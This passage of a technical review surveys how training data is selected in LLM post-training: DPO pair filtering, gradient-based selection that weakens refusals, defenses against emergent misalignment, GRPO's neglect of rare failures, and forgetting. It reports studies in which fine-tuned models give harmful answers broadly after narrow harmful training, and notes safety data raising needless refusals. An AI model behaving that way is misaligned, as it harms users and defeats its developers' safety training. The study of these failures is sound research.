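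However, a model fine-tuned on the better response alone learns to imitate a good answer but not what was wrong with the alternative. When a pair contrasts a careful refusal with a slightly careless one, that difference may be the main thing worth learning. Pang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which removing difficult pairs made DPO perform worse on tests of trustworthiness, a decline that might not show up in win rates on everyday prompts.

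Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite of Selective DPO. They keep only the hardest 10% of pairs. They tested this on four datasets, using the selected pairs either for DPO or to train a reward model, and it beat training on the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases. They found that keeping between 10% and 15% of pairs worked best.

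Qi and colleagues score each pair by the difference between the implicit rewards of the better and worse responses. Gao and colleagues' held-out loss is a function of the same difference and rises as the difference shrinks. The two methods therefore rank pairs by the same formula but keep opposite ends of the ranking. To calculate the score, Gao and colleagues use models trained on the other half of the same dataset, while Qi and colleagues use a separate model that has already been through preference training.

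The choice of scoring model may matter. A model trained on the same dataset gives a high loss to pairs that contradict the dataset's usual patterns, including its quirks. A separate model gives a large reward difference to pairs that teach what it has already learned, and those may be redundant. But this doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Qi and colleagues rank pairs with negative differences first. The separate model scores the rejected response higher in these pairs, so they should include many of the mislabeled ones. Until somebody explains the disagreement, a developer has little reason to trust either rule without testing it on their own model and data.

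### Safety after harmless fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished assistant on new tasks, which can weaken its refusals even if the new data contain nothing harmful. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied which examples are responsible. They fine-tuned two assistants on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and responses. Each run used 20% of the set, or 3,000 examples: those with the largest gradient norms, those with norms closest to the median, or a random sample.

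They then gave each model 520 harmful requests and had a safety classifier judge the replies. The table shows the share judged unsafe and how much each model retained of a second safety score, which measures how well a model keeps refusing after random changes to its parameters. A lower score means safety is more fragile.

| Fine-tuning examples | Qwen-2.5-7B: unsafe replies | Llama-3.1-8B: unsafe replies | Qwen: second score kept | Llama: second score kept |
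|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Near the median gradient | 5.8% | 4.9% | 83% | 88% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% | 73% | 78% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% | 62% | 72% |

After fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients, Qwen gave unsafe replies to about 96 of the 520 requests, up from about 11 before. Fine-tuning on random examples raised Qwen's rate by 10.6 percentage points, so most of the increase doesn't depend on selecting high-error examples. Choosing the largest gradients added another 5.7 points for Qwen and 5.3 for Llama. Bach and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary across repeated runs, but the selection methods rank in the same order for both models and both measures.

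Selecting examples for high loss would probably pick many of the same ones as selecting for high gradients. In a sample of 10,000 Dolly examples, the high-gradient group had an average loss of 5.23, compared with 2.33 for the middle group.

Bach and colleagues also tested the smallest gradients in a different experiment, which trained the models on four tasks in sequence: Dolly, grade-school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The learning rate was five times higher, and the unsafe rates are averages over the four stages and three random seeds. These differences explain why the middle group's unsafe rate for Qwen-2.5-7B is 5.8% in the Dolly experiment but 10.2% here.

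| Training data, four tasks | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random 20% | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Near the median gradient | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points around Llama's 18.3%. Bach and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the four stages. They conclude that safety loss rises steadily with gradient size, but that conclusion combines two experiments, because the four-task comparison includes no run on the largest gradients.

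Safer selection did little harm to task performance. Compared with training on random examples, training on examples with near-median gradients raised scores on the new tasks by 2.0 and 3.1 points for the two Qwen models and lowered them by 0.4 points for Llama. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients instead lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Calculating a gradient for each example made training take about 50% longer.

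### Reversion or a clash of formats

Bach and colleagues suspect that high-gradient examples pull a model back toward its behavior before safety training. On this view, pretraining used far more text than safety training, so a model tends to revert when further training disturbs it. An example has a large gradient where the model's habits differ most from the target response, and those may be the habits that safety training added.

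Their main evidence is the KL divergence of each fine-tuned model from the pretrained model and from the original assistant. For Qwen, training on the examples with the largest gradients gave a divergence of 0.14 from the pretrained model and 0.25 from the original assistant. Training on examples near the median gave 0.18 and 0.17. Llama showed the same pattern. The high-gradient models ended up closer to the pretrained model than the others did, but the comparison doesn't include the original assistant's divergence from the pretrained model, so it doesn't show how far any of them moved back.

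The evidence from gradient directions is weaker. Bach and colleagues compared each example's gradient with the direction from the assistant's parameters to the pretrained model's, using only the parameters that safety and instruction training had changed most. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the similarity was 0.119 for high-gradient examples and 0.104 for middle ones. In a different part of Llama's last layer, it was 0.104 and 0.102. There was no significant relationship in Llama's last layer as a whole or in either model's middle layers.

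The sign of the similarity is also a problem. Training moves parameters opposite to the gradient, so as Bach and colleagues define the two directions, a positive similarity would mean that a training step moves the model away from the pretrained parameters. Unless their code reversed the sign, this result counts slightly against reversion.

Their own audit of the data suggests a simpler explanation. The high-gradient examples were mostly not unusual in content. They had very short answers.

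| Average | Smallest gradients | Near the median | Largest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.35 | 3.89 | 16.77 |
| Loss | 1.67 | 2.33 | 5.23 |
| Answer length in tokens | 202 | 55 | 12 |

Classification tasks made up 28.6% of the high-gradient group, and questions answered from a given passage another 15.2%. The assistant would normally answer in full sentences, so a target of one or two words gets a high loss. Short answers also tend to have larger gradients because, if the loss is averaged over tokens and the tokens' gradients are roughly independent, the gradient norm is inversely proportional to the square root of the answer's length. This effect alone would make the high-gradient group's norm about 2.2 times the middle group's. The measured ratio was 4.3, so length could account for much of the difference but not all.

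A clash of formats explains the large gradients, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model stops refusing. Refusals may depend on the assistant's usual style. A model that normally declines in a polite sentence or two may lose that habit when it learns to give the bare answer immediately. Reversion could happen at the same time. If a pretrained model is also more likely to give a bare answer, becoming terser would bring the model closer to its pretrained version, whether or not training had undone anything specific to safety.

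Bach and colleagues argue that the kind of example matters more than the size of the update, because gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set length, barely helped. In the four-task experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B, the unsafe rate was 36.7% with the standard clipping setting, 31.2% with the best one, and 10.2% with selection near the median. But clipping normally acts on the combined gradient of a whole batch, so a high-gradient example keeps the same share of the update. The optimizer they used also rescales updates, which cancels much of the effect of shrinking every gradient. Clipping each example's gradient separately would be a better test.

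The most useful experiment would rewrite the short answers in the assistant's own style while keeping their content. If the model then stayed safe, developers could fix the problem by reformatting the data, without discarding four fifths of it or calculating a gradient for every example. Comparing high- and low-gradient examples with answers of the same length would also help. Format is the better supported explanation for the large gradients, but Bach and colleagues report neither test, so the cause of the safety loss is still unknown.

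### Using a loss gap for protection

Error can also help choose data that protect a model. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) studied emergent misalignment, a more severe failure than weakened refusals. In this failure, fine-tuning a model on bad behavior in one narrow area, such as subtly harmful medical advice, leads it to give harmful answers to unrelated everyday questions.

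A simple defense is to mix some ordinary, well-behaved examples into the fine-tuning data. Kaczér and colleagues tried to choose better ones by measuring how much higher each candidate's loss was under misaligned models than under an aligned model, then adding the examples with the largest gaps. The method resembles reducible loss, with the misaligned models in place of the current model and the aligned one as the reference. A large gap indicates behavior that the misaligned models have lost, whereas a high loss under a single model could mean only that the text is hard to predict.

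Another version also removes refusals from the selected examples. The table averages results over four harmful datasets, covering code, legal advice, medical advice and security advice, with added data equal to 5% of the fine-tuning set. An answer counts as misaligned if a judge model rates it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Answers below 50 for coherence count as incoherent.

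| Added examples | 7B: misaligned | 7B: incoherent | 32B: misaligned | 32B: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 30.3% | 7.7% |
| Random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| Largest loss gap | 2.3% | 17.0% | 11.3% | 10.5% |
| Largest loss gap, refusals removed | 1.0% | 13.4% | 4.5% | 7.7% |

Most of the improvement came from adding well-behaved data, however it was chosen. Selecting by loss gap alone was no better than random selection at 7B, and at 32B it was worse on three of the four datasets. Removing refusals improved the results at both sizes, but no variant removes refusals from randomly chosen data, so it is unclear how much the loss gap contributes. Each score comes from a single training run.

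The case for selecting by loss gap is stronger when more data is added. When the added data equaled 50% of the fine-tuning set, examples chosen by loss gap alone reduced misaligned answers to 0.5% in the 32B model, compared with 1.0% for random examples. The 7B model gave incoherent answers 26% of the time with random examples, 17% with examples chosen by loss gap, and 13% when refusals were also removed.

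The scoring models don't need to have been trained on the harmful data in question. For the code dataset, Kaczér and colleagues chose the protective examples with models trained on bad legal, medical and security advice, and misaligned answers in the 7B model still fell from 4.0% to 0.3% with refusals removed. Scoring also takes little compute, about 0.7 GPU-hours for 10,000 candidates by their estimate, and the same selection can be reused for many fine-tuning runs.

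In another variant, the original model wrote the added responses. At 32B, with 5% added data, this reduced misaligned answers to 5.1%, about the same as with random examples, but only 1.8% of answers were incoherent. Examples in a model's own style may disturb the model less. That fits the format explanation for Bach and colleagues' results, though this experiment doesn't test that explanation directly.

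None of these methods stops the model from learning the narrow harmful behavior. After training on bad medical advice, the 7B model gave misaligned answers to held-out medical questions 52% of the time, with or without the selected examples. Kaczér and colleagues wanted this, because a company that sells fine-tuning needs customers' training to take effect. The defense only stops harm from spreading to other subjects, so the company still has to detect harmful training data.

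### Choosing safety examples by behavior

A trainer can also ignore error and choose safety examples by the behavior they demonstrate. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added a small number of examples from a pool of 2,483 written to teach safe behavior.

They first sorted the pool by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused. They then added 50 examples of one kind at a time, and refusals of harmful requests protected the model best. Next, they tried to cover different types of harm. Their most reliable method uses only refusals of harmful requests and draws evenly from each harm category. The table shows the average harmfulness of the model's replies to 700 harmful prompts, on a scale from 0 to 4. Without any safety examples, the average was 2.37.

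| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals, spread across categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The advantage is largest at around 100 to 150 examples. By interpolation, 150 chosen examples protected the model about as well as 205 random ones. With 500 or more, random choice was nearly as good. On a second benchmark, of disguised harmful requests, 150 random examples reduced the share of unsafe replies from about 58% to 27%, and 150 chosen ones to 20%.

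Pham and colleagues' headline claim is a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% additional data. The reduction matches the result of a related method, which chose 100 refusals by their similarity to known types of harm and lowered the harmfulness score to 1.39. But 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000, so the method needs ten times as much additional data as stated, though that is still a small amount.

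The selection also helped in tests on four other models with 50 and 100 examples, although the gain on Mistral nearly disappeared at 100. More safety data made the models refuse more harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. A small, well-chosen set may therefore be better than a large one even when more safety examples are readily available.

Refusals were the most useful examples for Pham and colleagues, while Kaczér and colleagues got better results after removing them. The difference probably comes from what each group measured. Pham and colleagues tested whether a model would refuse harmful requests, which is the behavior refusals demonstrate. Kaczér and colleagues asked ordinary open-ended questions, where a good answer is helpful and harmless and a refusal is rarely appropriate. A loss or gradient norm doesn't show which of these behaviors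 an example teaches, so a developer who wants to protect one of them also has to look at the examples' content.

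## Are rare cases starved?

A case can be rare because that kind of prompt is rare in the data, such as questions in a language that few users speak, or because it is a rare failure on a common prompt. For example, a model might handle an everyday request correctly 999 times and get it badly wrong the next time. Selection by error can give rare kinds of prompt more training, because models usually do badly on material they have seldom seen. It tends to miss rare failures, because a prompt that the model nearly always gets right appears to need no more training.

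### Failures that eight rollouts miss

GRPO can correct a rare failure only if the failure appears among the rollouts. The table applies the earlier formula for unanimous groups to small failure rates, with eight rollouts per group. Its values are calculated rather than measured, and they assume independent rollouts.

| True failure rate | Groups of eight with a failure | Average number of groups until one has a failure |
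|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 125 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 1,250 |

If a prompt's failure rate is 1%, all eight answers are correct in 92% of groups, which gives the prompt a priority of 0. But at 95% confidence, eight correct answers in a row rule out only failure rates above about 31%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 correct answers in a row, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

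On a request that a million people make, a failure rate of 0.1% means a thousand failures.

When a failure turns up, the model gets a strong correction, and the prompt's priority jumps to 0.109. But on the next visit, the priority has a 92% chance of falling back to 0.

### What filtering loses

As noted earlier, discarding a unanimous group after generation loses no reward gradient. Other parts of the procedure do the damage.

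Skipping a prompt before generation starves rare cases most directly, because the model never writes the response that would show the failure. Suppose a trainer uses the GRESO rule described earlier and attempts a prompt on only one turn in eight after three unanimous groups. A prompt with a 1% failure rate then gives a mixed group on about 1% of its turns instead of 7.7%.

The history behind such decisions also goes out of date. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) describes a method that selects prompts first by their history and then with an online check. In a case study on MATH problems, most of the prompts that passed the first stage but failed the second were relatively easy, so the history was not a reliable filter. It led the first stage to keep prompts from which the model had little left to learn. Outdated history could just as easily cause a method to skip a prompt on which the model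 has become worse.

Refilling the batch can also shrink a task's share of it. Suppose half the prompts concern safety and half mathematics, and that 5% of the safety groups and 50% of the mathematics groups are mixed. After the trainer discards unanimous groups and refills the batch from the same mixture, safety makes up about 9% of it. This skew, which Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) warn about in *Multi-Task GRPO*, can undo a trainer's decision to give a weak task more weight.

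Plain GRPO has the same skew, however. Refilling puts more active groups in each batch, 3.6 times as many in this example, and ten in eleven of them are mathematics. The model can therefore change more at each step, while most of the safety prompts it currently handles well contribute nothing to the update.

Some trainers also limit drift with a KL penalty. The penalty applies to every rollout, including those in unanimous groups, so discarding a group removes its contribution to the penalty. Even when the trainer keeps the full penalty, it preserves old good behavior but resists anything the model has learned since reinforcement learning began, if the reference is the model from before that training. Neither DAPO nor Fatemi's experiment used a KL penalty.

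### Do solved prompts drift?

A model can get worse at a solved prompt while it trains on others, because it uses the same parameters for all prompts. Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPO*, tried to measure this on Qwen3-8B-Base. At each training step, they recorded which mathematics problems the model solved in all 16 rollouts. After the next step, they tested the updated model on those problems without training on the results. Average accuracy fell from 100% to about 95%.

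Much or all of that drop could be a statistical artifact. Choosing problems that the model answered correctly 16 times out of 16 includes some on which it was lucky. If true pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chosen problems would average 17/18, or 94.4%, on a second test of the same model. Real pass rates cluster near 0 and 1, which should raise that average, so part of the drop may be real. Testing the same model twice would settle this, but Liao and colleagues don't report doing so.

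Their method, Mastery-Consolidated Policy Optimization (MCPO), keeps fully solved prompts in the batch and penalizes changes in the model's responses to them from one update to the next. The penalty applies only when a token's log probability changes by more than 0.01, which is a change of about 1% in its probability. MCPO also gives more weight to prompts that the model solves more than half the time. A group with 15 correct answers out of 16 gets about twice the weight it would get under GRPO, so a rare failure counts for more when it appears.

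The table compares the parts of the method on Qwen3-8B-Base, by average accuracy over eight attempts.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.0% | 30.8% | 84.4% |
| Extra weight only | 40.4% | 31.7% | 84.1% |
| Penalty on drift only | 44.2% | 33.8% | 86.3% |
| Both (MCPO) | 44.6% | 33.3% | 86.6% |

Nearly all the accuracy gain came from the penalty, which supports the idea that drift does harm. However, each AIME test has only 30 questions, and Liao and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

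Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*. Starting from one checkpoint, they put the same solved prompts back into training either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. They compared how many prompts the model still solved in all 16 rollouts. The number was lower with delayed review, and the gap grew with the delay. Because both groups used the same prompts, luck in choosing them can't explain the gap.

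Training only on difficult material seems to have a similar drawback. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), models trained on hard problems became more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. But their single-attempt accuracy fell with prolonged training, apparently because they were forgetting easier problems.

### Reviewing old prompts

Qin and colleagues turned their finding into a method called ReMind, which keeps a queue of solved prompts. Each newly solved prompt enters the queue with probability 0.25. Every fifth step, queued prompts replace 10% of the batch, and the model answers them again. A prompt leaves the queue if all eight of its new answers are correct, and otherwise returns to the back.

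On eight benchmarks that combine images and text, ReMind raised GRPO's average score from 60.3 to 64.1, compared with 61.3 for MCPO. Three more ReMind runs gave nearly the same result. Most of the benefit came from reviewing old prompts at all, since choosing them at random from everything the model had seen gave 62.9. Raising the share of training spent on review from 2% to 10% lowered the score to 62.8.

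In about 21% of reviews, the model gave at least one wrong answer. Like the MCPO measurement, this figure overstates forgetting because some of the prompts had only looked solved. The distinction matters little for training, since the model still needs practice on both kinds of prompt.

ReMind can detect a large drop in a prompt's pass rate but will usually miss a rare failure. If the pass rate has dropped to 80%, a review has an 83% chance of catching it. If the model fails 1% of the time, the prompt has a 92% chance of passing and leaving the queue. Qin and colleagues tried sending such prompts back for further review within the same budget and saw no improvement in the average score, but reducing failures this rare would barely change an average score.

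Fatemi's scheduler instead keeps fully solved and fully unsolved problems in separate pools and retests those it has gone longest without testing. Every ten steps, it draws one problem from the solved pool and three from the unsolved pool. A problem returns to normal training if the model now gives a wrong answer to a solved one or a right answer to an unsolved one. The experiment did not test the handling of solved problems, because no problem entered the solved pool in 250 steps.

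At that rate, large pools take a very long time to revisit. The following figures are derivations.

| Pool of 1,000 problems | Steps for one pass | Steps until a given problem shows a failure, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved | 3,333 | – |
| Solved, true failure rate 1% | 10,000 | about 130,000 |
| Solved, true failure rate 0.1% | 10,000 | about 1.25 million |

Retesting all 1,000 solved problems every 250 steps would average four retests per step. Fatemi's batches contain four problems, so this would double generation.

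Tracking failures by type of prompt would be more practical. If 1,000 similar prompts each have a 1% failure rate, sampling one group of eight responses to each would produce about 80 failures. Nearly every prompt would look solved on its own, but the total would show that the type still needed work.

### Rescuing rare kinds of prompt

Selection by error is more promising when the prompts themselves are rare. If their loss is high, selection can train the model on them several times as often as random sampling would. In RLVR, however, this works only if the model sometimes succeeds on them.

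Experiments with labeled classes show that the rescue of rare cases is unreliable. *REDUCR* (Bankes, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2023) compared several selection rules by the accuracy of each model on its worst class. The datasets included Clothing-1M, which has unevenly represented classes and unreliable labels, and MNLI and QQP, which contain sentence pairs.

| Dataset | Uniform | Highest loss | RHO-LOSS | REDUCR |
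|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.0% | 76.1% | 78.8% | 83.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 64.7% | 64.8% | 69.4% | 75.3% |
| Clothing-1M | 39.2% | 40.4% | 27.8% | 53.9% |
| MNLI | 74.7% | 74.6% | 76.7% | 79.5% |
| QQP | 73.2% | 80.0% | 78.2% | 86.6% |

Selecting by loss clearly helped the worst class on QQP but hardly helped it elsewhere. RHO-LOSS, which selects by reducible loss, did much worse than uniform sampling on the worst class of Clothing-1M, even though its average accuracy was higher (71.1% against 69.6%). A class that is rare in the holdout data has little effect on the total holdout loss, so selecting data to reduce that total can neglect the class.

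REDUCR gives each class its own weight and its own reference model. It works in three steps:

- For each candidate example, it subtracts the loss under every class's reference model from the current loss and sets negative results to zero.
- It adds up these differences using the class weights and trains on the highest-scoring tenth of the candidates.
- It raises the weights of classes on which the model still has a high holdout loss.

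REDUCR trains each reference model with extra weight on one class, so the model specializes in that class. If even that model can't predict an example, the example is probably noise. This lets REDUCR favor a weak class without favoring every mislabeled example in it.

Bankes and colleagues also made one class of CIFAR-10 artificially rare, at 1% of the training data. For one of the two classes they tried, REDUCR's median worst-class accuracy was 14% higher than RHO-LOSS's. On the full datasets, REDUCR roughly matched or exceeded RHO-LOSS in average accuracy, so helping the worst class did not cause a large loss of accuracy on the others.

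The main obstacle is that somebody has to define the classes and supply holdout examples of each. The computation required also grows with the number of classes. For CIFAR-100, Bankes and colleagues reduced it by sorting the 100 classes into 20 groups. A language model's training data has no ready-made list of classes, and a trainer can't give extra weight to a kind of prompt that nobody has thought to label.

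### Helping the worst-served group

The same idea applies to groups of people. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adapts DPO to minimize the loss of the worst-served group instead of the average loss. It also adds a description of the group to each prompt, so the model can learn different answers for different groups.

After each example, the algorithm multiplies the weight of the example's group by an exponential of the loss, with a correction for the group's size, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. A group with persistently high losses therefore gains weight quickly. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.9 and 0.5, and the step size for weights is 0.01. After 500 updates, the group with the higher loss would have about 88% of the weight.

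The researchers tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B and a variant of DPO with a squared loss. Over five runs, the method improved both loss and accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. In simulations, it also helped when groups were equal in size but had different preferences, a case where weighting by group size alone can't help.

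The groups in this test were countries, though, so the method did not protect minorities within a country. For each question, Ramesh and colleagues treated a country's most popular answer as the better response and another answer as the worse one. If 55% of a country chose one option and 45% another, the training data recorded only the preference of the 55%. The method also helps little when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, and focusing on the worst group can lower average performance.

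In reinforcement learning with GRPO, loss doesn't reliably identify the worst task, because it can be zero both when a model always succeeds and when it always fails. *Multi-Task GRPO* therefore adjusts task weights according to reward. Using reward alone shifted nearly all the weight to whichever task was currently worst, neglecting the others, so the researchers stabilized the weights by also counting how much each task was improving. To make the weights take effect, their sampler keeps drawing prompts until each task has its intended share of prompts with both successful and failed responses, or until it reaches a limit.

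In a test with nine reasoning tasks, this raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 points over GRPO and 6 points over DAPO. The setting that did best on the worst task had lower average accuracy than gentler settings.

Worst-group methods don't solve the problem of rare failures. If a model passed 99% of safety prompts and 50% of mathematics problems, these methods would shift weight from safety to mathematics. A trainer who needs a 99.9% pass rate on the safety prompts would have to compare each task with its own target instead of with the other tasks.

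### When the worst group has noisy labels

A group can also have a high loss because its labels are wrong. If 20% of a group's yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, its average loss can't fall below about 0.50 without memorization. The model would then seem to handle a correctly labeled minority with a loss of 0.4 better, however much it still had to learn about that minority.

*Focus on the Common Good* (2021) reports an experiment of this kind with two majority groups of 450 examples each, one of which had 20% of its labels flipped, and a minority of 100. Group DRO, a standard method that gives more weight to groups with high loss, trained only on the noisy majority and neglected the minority it should have helped.

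Label noise spread across all groups also does damage. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the kind of bird, and the rare groups are those where it doesn't. According to *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% with clean labels to 52.2% when 30% of labels were wrong.

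Methods that work without group labels face the same difficulty. One of them, JTT, trains a first model and then gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) shows that when labels were noisy, JTT mainly gave extra weight to the mislabeled examples. The paper proposes giving extra weight only to sets of examples that a simple rule can pick out, such as birds on an unusual background. This excludes randomly mislabeled examples, because no simple rule picks them out.

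Some methods of helping a minority still work when labels are noisy. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) weights examples by their estimated effect on a separate target set. It gave almost all the mislabeled minority examples weights near zero, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly with up to 40% of the labels corrupted. The target set has to be accurate, so the method needs the same kind of trusted data as reducible loss.

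Group-robust preference optimization has the same weakness in principle, though the paper introducing it includes no test with noisy labels. With the ordinary DPO loss, a group whose preferences split evenly and unpredictably on every question has an average loss of at least 0.69. Its weight would keep growing relative to that of any group with a lower loss, even after the model had learned all it could about both.

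### Tests on safety prompts

No published experiment appears to have compared refusals, honesty or other safety behavior in the same model trained with and without pass-rate filtering. The argument that rare cases are neglected therefore rests on arithmetic and on evidence of forgetting in mathematics and visual reasoning.

The closest evidence comes from *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used GRPO to train reasoning models on harmful requests. In their preliminary study, half the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe. A pass-rate filter would skip these prompts as unsolvable. On difficult prompts, the rate of unsafe responses stayed high while the responses became more varied. The researchers attribute this to the entropy bonus, which rewards variety. Without a reward difference between responses, the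 bonus can spread probability over many unsafe answers.

Beacon, a proposed remedy, trains the model directly on a safe example response to each harmful prompt, which works even when all eight rollouts fail. It also drops the rollouts with the least informative advantages and changes how training treats harmless prompts. On Qwen3-8B, the average error over three tests of harmful responses and one of unnecessary refusals was 15.5% with GRPO and 1.9% with Beacon. Most of the improvement came without the example responses. The rollout filter alone lowered the error to 5.2%, and adding the examples lowered it to 2.4%.

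These results cover prompts that the model almost always fails, so they don't show what happens to a refusal that works 99.9% of the time. A direct test would be to train two models on the same mixture with the same generation budget, filter by pass rate in only one run, and then sample many responses to safety prompts that both models appear to have solved. Distinguishing a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.2% rate at two standard errors would take about 12,000 responses from each model.

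## Which behaviours are reinforced on the chosen prompts?

The sampler selects the prompts a model trains on, and the reward determines which of the model's responses to them become more likely. Two prompts with the same pass rate and priority can therefore reinforce very different behaviours.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the change in how common a behavior is after one update exactly equals the covariance between whether a response shows the behavior and the factor by which the update multiplies that response's probability. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits change under natural selection. A behavior spreads if the responses that show it gain more probability than the others, even if the reward doesn't target it.

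A simplified version shows how the sampler and the reward combine. Suppose an update changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If a share b of the responses to a prompt show some behavior, one visit to that prompt changes b in proportion to

b(1 − b) × (pass rate with the behavior − pass rate without it)

Suppose a model checks its work in half its answers to a problem, and is right 60% of the time when it checks and 40% when it doesn't. The push toward checking is the share of answers that check, times the share that don't, times the difference in accuracy, which is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. On another problem, the model is right half the time whether it checks or not, so the push is 0. Both problems have a pass rate of 0.5 and therefore the maximum priority, but only training on the first one reinforces checking.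 The total effect on a behavior is the push on each prompt times the number of times that prompt is visited, summed over all prompts.

### Which correct answers gain

In practice, the correct answers that were already common tend to gain the most under GRPO. GRPO gives every correct rollout in a group the same advantage, which by itself would make all correct answers grow in proportion.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025) showed this in *Rewarding the Unlikely* by training a model to write proofs in Lean, where a program checks every step, so faulty reasoning couldn't earn a reward by luck. They trained it on 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each, and discarded groups of attempts that all succeeded or all failed. On 200 held-out theorems, GRPO clearly raised the chance of finding a proof within 16 or fewer attempts, but with several hundred attempts, the trained model did worse than the original.

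To find out why, He and colleagues ranked the attempts at 800 training theorems by their probability under the starting model. They then checked which correct proofs had become more likely by the end of training. The common proofs had often become more likely, but the rarest almost never had.

Rare solutions matter most to someone who can make many attempts. If training raises a success rate of 1/2 by a fifth, single-attempt accuracy rises by 10 points, but success within 512 attempts was already nearly certain. The same relative increase from a success rate of 1/512 raises the chance of success within 512 attempts from 63% to 70%.

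As a remedy, He and colleagues propose the unlikeliness reward, which reduces the reward for a correct answer by up to 25%, with larger reductions for answers that are more probable relative to the rest of their group. Suppose three of eight answers are correct: the most probable, the fourth most probable and the least probable. Their rewards become 0.75, 0.84 and 0.97, and their advantages before any division become +0.43, +0.52 and +0.65, instead of +0.625 each. Wrong answers still get 0. The adjustment has no effect on prompts that the model always solves, because the trainer drops unanimous groups before applying it.

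Taking more gradient steps on each batch also helped. GRPO's clipping stops reinforcing a response once its probability has risen by a set fraction. The common solutions seem to reach that limit first, so the later steps reinforce the rare ones. The table shows how many training theorems each model solved within its 32 attempts. Training made one pass through the data, so every theorem was new to the model when it came up.

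| Training | Passes over each batch | Theorems solved, of 9,600 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 1 | 7,860 |
| GRPO | 2 | 8,008 |
| GRPO | 3 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 2 | 8,065 |

The best version solved 358 more theorems than the untrained model, while ordinary GRPO solved 153 more, but its success rate within one or two attempts was slightly lower. All the modified runs also used a KL penalty five times as strong, though He et al. report that the stronger penalty made little difference by itself.

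One explanation for the bias towards common solutions is the optimizer. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, offer another, based on how often each solution gets sampled. If one correct method has a probability of 40% and another 10%, a group of eight rollouts contains the first 3.2 times on average and the second 0.8 times. Each correct rollout gets the same advantage, so the common method gets four times as much reinforcement in total. They prove that the gap then tends to widen, and that it widens faster as it grows. A method that stops appearing in the samples gets no reinforcement, and it loses probability as the others gain.

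They confirmed this in a toy task with three correct outputs, where they could track every probability exactly. GRPO concentrated probability on the correct output that was most likely at the start. When all the outputs started out equally likely, GRPO amplified whichever correct one was sampled more often by chance, so the model's final preference was arbitrary. The effect is less clear-cut in a real network, where solution methods share parameters and training on one can improve another.

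Lochab and colleagues' method, UCPO, keeps the total advantage of the correct answers the same but shifts it toward underrepresented ones. They tested it on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and five mathematics benchmarks. The share of problems solved at least once in many attempts rose by as much as 10 percentage points, or three problems out of 30, with 64 attempts on AIME 2024. The equations in correct answers were up to 45% more varied.

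Prompt selection could speed up this narrowing. Suppose the correct answers to a prompt are split between two methods in given proportions. The formula of Lochab and colleagues implies that, when GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the leading method pulls ahead at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the prompt's success rate. Prioritized samplers usually use the same quantity as the priority, so they would train the model most on prompts where variety disappears fastest. This prediction is derived from the formula, and there is some evidence against it. Lochab and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Plyusov and colleagues that easy prompts cause the strongest concentration. If so, a sampler that skips easy prompts would preserve some variety.

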